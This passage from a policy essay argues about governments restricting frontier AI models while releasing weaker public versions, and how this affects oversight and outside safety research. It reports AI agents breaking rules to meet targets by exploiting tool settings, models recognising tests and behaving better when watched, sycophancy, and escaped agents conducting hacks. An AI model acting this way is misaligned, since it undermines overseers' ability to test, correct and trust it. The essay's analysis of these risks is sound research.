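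Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, which is a good reason to let elected officials decide how the government uses AI. It is a weaker reason to let them keep the strongest models secret, because voters can't judge uses they don't know about. Voters also elect Congress, so an intelligence agency that hides a model from Congress doesn't have voters' consent just because they elected the president.

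Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also count the leaders of AI projects among the people who could stage a coup. A company's exclusive access to a model usually ends when it sells the model, and competitors soon sell something similar. A two-tier regime would make that access last longer, because the company's staff would still build the restricted model and be the first to use it.

An agency and a company that share control of a model could check each other, but the Pentagon dispute shows how the government can weaken the company's side of that check. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk in September, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel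 designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Both courts could rule because the dispute was public, and a dispute over a classified model might not be.

### When research on the public model carries over

Much of what people know about AI misbehaviour comes from researchers outside the companies. They check whether models deceive users, cheat on tasks or flatter people instead of correcting them. In a two-tier regime they could test only the public model, and the value of their results would depend on how the company had weakened it.

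Findings about the public version carry over best to the restricted one when both share the same weights. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters, so Anthropic expected the two to be about equally aligned, or likely to behave as their developer intends. An outsider who caught Fable deceiving users would have learned something about Mythos too. But Fable's filters pass hacking questions to an older model, so outsiders could not study how Mythos behaves when it hacks.

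If the public gets an older or smaller model, researchers have to assume that the stronger one behaves similarly. Anthropic relied partly on this assumption in April 2026, when it assessed Mythos Preview, which it was not selling to the public. It reasoned that earlier models had shown no sign of secretly pursuing dangerous goals, so a new model from a similar training process probably would not either. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave this argument less weight than before, because the jump in ability from the previous model was unusually large. Anthropic also wrote that the difference in ability "significantly limits our confidence" that findings from weaker models it had deliberately trained to misbehave would apply to Mythos Preview.

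Comparisons of larger and smaller models support this caution. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether AI agents would break rules under pressure to meet a performance target. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) looked for internal signs that models could tell a test from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

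| Behaviour | Model family | What happened in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules to meet a target | gpt-oss | Worse: unsafe in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one was safe |
| Breaking rules to meet a target | Qwen3.6 | Better: safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one was unsafe, and the reverse in 1.2% |
| Sycophancy (higher is worse) | Gemini 2.5 | Worse: 1.94 against 1.71 |
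| Sycophancy (higher is worse) | Gemini 3.0 | Slightly better: 1.46 against 1.53 |
| Telling tests from real use | Gemma 2 | Weaker: 0.59 in the largest against 0.76 in the smallest |
| Telling tests from real use | Qwen 2.5 | No steady trend across six sizes |

In the gpt-oss case, greater ability caused the misbehaviour. The larger model read the source code of its tools, found settings it could change and exploited them. The smaller model ran the tools as they were, so testing it would not have revealed the misbehaviour.

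The results on recognising tests matter because a model that knows it is being tested could behave better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) found that this awareness rose smoothly with size across 15 models from four families. Manek disputes this because Chaudhary and colleagues tested only one or two sizes of most families. If Manek is right, researchers can't reliably predict a restricted model's awareness from a public model's, even when the same company trained both.

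Canale gives a mathematical reason why studying small models can be misleading. Suppose the work needed to correct a problem is *a* × size<sup>*α*</sup>, where a higher *α* means the work grows faster with model size. In the invented example below, correcting sycophancy takes 10 × size<sup>0.5</sup> hours and correcting deception takes size<sup>1.2</sup> hours.

| Model size | Sycophancy | Deception | Total | Forecast from the two smallest models |
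|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 47 | |
| 100 | 100 | 251 | 351 | 205 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3,981 | 4,297 | 884 |

Researchers with only the two smallest models would see mostly sycophancy and underestimate the work needed for the largest by a factor of almost five. Canale proves that this kind of underestimate follows whenever the total is a sum of such curves with different exponents. Real problems may not follow such curves, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

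A stronger model can also be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but rated its overall risk higher than earlier models', because it was more capable and staff let it do more unsupervised. Suppose a public model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, while a restricted one misbehaves once in 5,000 tasks and does $20,000 of damage each time. The average damage per task rises from $1 to $4. Outsiders would need to know how the government used its model, as well as how the model behaved, to estimate that damage.

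### What voters and legislators would misjudge

People without the restricted model would tend to judge AI by the version they could use. This already happens with undisclosed models. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney note that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, which had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition and would stay unreleased for months. They write that the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of such models. Fortune reports that a secret, unreleased model played a part in the hacks by OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026.

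A long gap would make it harder to write laws in time. Suppose legislators judge AI by a public model that is a year behind, and their law takes effect after 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act would. By then the restricted model would be 30 months ahead of the public model they judged. If its time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would be about 320 times as long as that public model's, compared with 32 times if there were no one-year gap.

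Secrecy can also make people overestimate a capability. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the following year, secret satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was far ahead. An agency that wanted a bigger budget or tighter restrictions could exaggerate what its AI model can do, and few people could contradict it.

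### Kokotajlo's case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the strongest version of the argument about lost knowledge in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. He expects a company that builds it to keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger AI.

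Perhaps a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was safe. Company leaders and some White House officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. These leaders and officials would have reasons to believe that all was well, and they would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo thinks rushed development would produce many faults, and that at least a few would lead the system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. A single fault of that kind could be catastrophic in an AI more capable than its overseers.

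He also expects companies and the White House to cooperate instead of checking each other. If a project's leaders hid what they were doing from the president, a whistleblower might get the project shut down. If they told him early and asked for help with security, he would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would inform rivals and make them race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out through spying even if the American public doesn't. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, because Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

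That answers the objection only for rivals with good spies. A smaller company, a criminal group or a poorer country might learn from a public announcement that something was possible, and start work on it sooner. Soviet spies also obtained technical details of the bomb that helped Soviet scientists build their own, so secrecy about methods still matters even when a rival knows a project exists. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things earlier, and he would not let terrorists have the weights. He wants the public to know what the strongest systems can do and how their developers justify calling them safe.

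The disagreement is mostly about which information helps a rival. A rival can learn from a test score that something can be done, and from a training method how to do it. It is unclear how much Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do helped Z.ai build GLM-5.3.

### How the effects grow with the gap

With a gap of three months, a victim of government hacking could soon get a model that finds the same flaws, though the government would keep whatever it had already copied. With a gap of a year, the restricted model could handle tasks about ten times as long as the public model could, and the government would have longer to use its advantage. Under a fixed cap on public models' capabilities, the advantage would keep growing, especially if the restricted model sped up the government's own AI research.

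Outside research would also become less useful. If a study takes six months, its results apply to a model that is at least six months old. If the public version is also a year behind the restricted one, the results apply to a model at least 18 months behind the restricted model. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months of 2026, so an 18-month gap could span many changes in how a company trains its models.

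Some effects would come suddenly, because a model that is slightly better on average might be the first that can break into a particular phone or do an analyst's whole job. If test scores were classified, the public might not know that the restricted model could do these things.

### Letting outsiders in without ending the secrecy

A government could clear some outside evaluators to test the restricted model, but they would need more access than evaluators usually get now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most outside testing of frontier models as limited to sending questions and reading answers, when the developer allows it. Companies also limit the number of requests and update models during tests. When their servers are overloaded, they sometimes substitute a weaker model without notice, so an evaluator could unknowingly report on the wrong model.

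Deeper access could include the model's internal workings, its training data and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes several levels of access. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger but increases the risk of leaks. The developer could reduce that risk by dividing duties among evaluators. Congress could choose some of the evaluators so that the agency using the model would not choose them all.

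Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its report on Mythos Preview but planned to show them to certain outside reviewers and ask whether the removals were justified. Cleared reviewers of a government model could similarly publish their view of whether officials were hiding dangers or only technical details.

A few dozen people with security clearances could not replace open research. Kokotajlo wants at least 10,000 outside researchers to have monitored access to every model a company still uses internally, and thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. A clearance system would also exclude many foreign researchers, and an agency that disliked an evaluator's findings might try to revoke the evaluator's clearance.

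Scheduled disclosure would inform the public. Kokotajlo suggests that once a company's models reach set scores, it should publish its best internal results on every important ability. A government could instead publish on set dates. If it finished a restricted model in January, it could release in April the main test scores and the names of the partners using the model. The list would have to include any political party with access, which would make the favouritism Conner describes much harder to hide.

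Once a restriction ended, the government could let researchers test the formerly restricted model and check which of their findings about the public model also held for it. These comparisons would help them judge how far research on the next public model applies to its restricted counterpart.

Disclosure gets harder as the classified model's lead grows. Rivals three months behind would learn little from scores published after a three-month delay. Rivals a year behind would learn from the same scores what is possible nine months before they could reach it themselves, so officials would want to wait longer just when the public was most out of date. As a compromise, officials could publish only how many months the public model trails the classified one, as measured by the cleared evaluators. Voters would then know how outdated their picture of AI was, and rivals would learn little about how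 to catch up.
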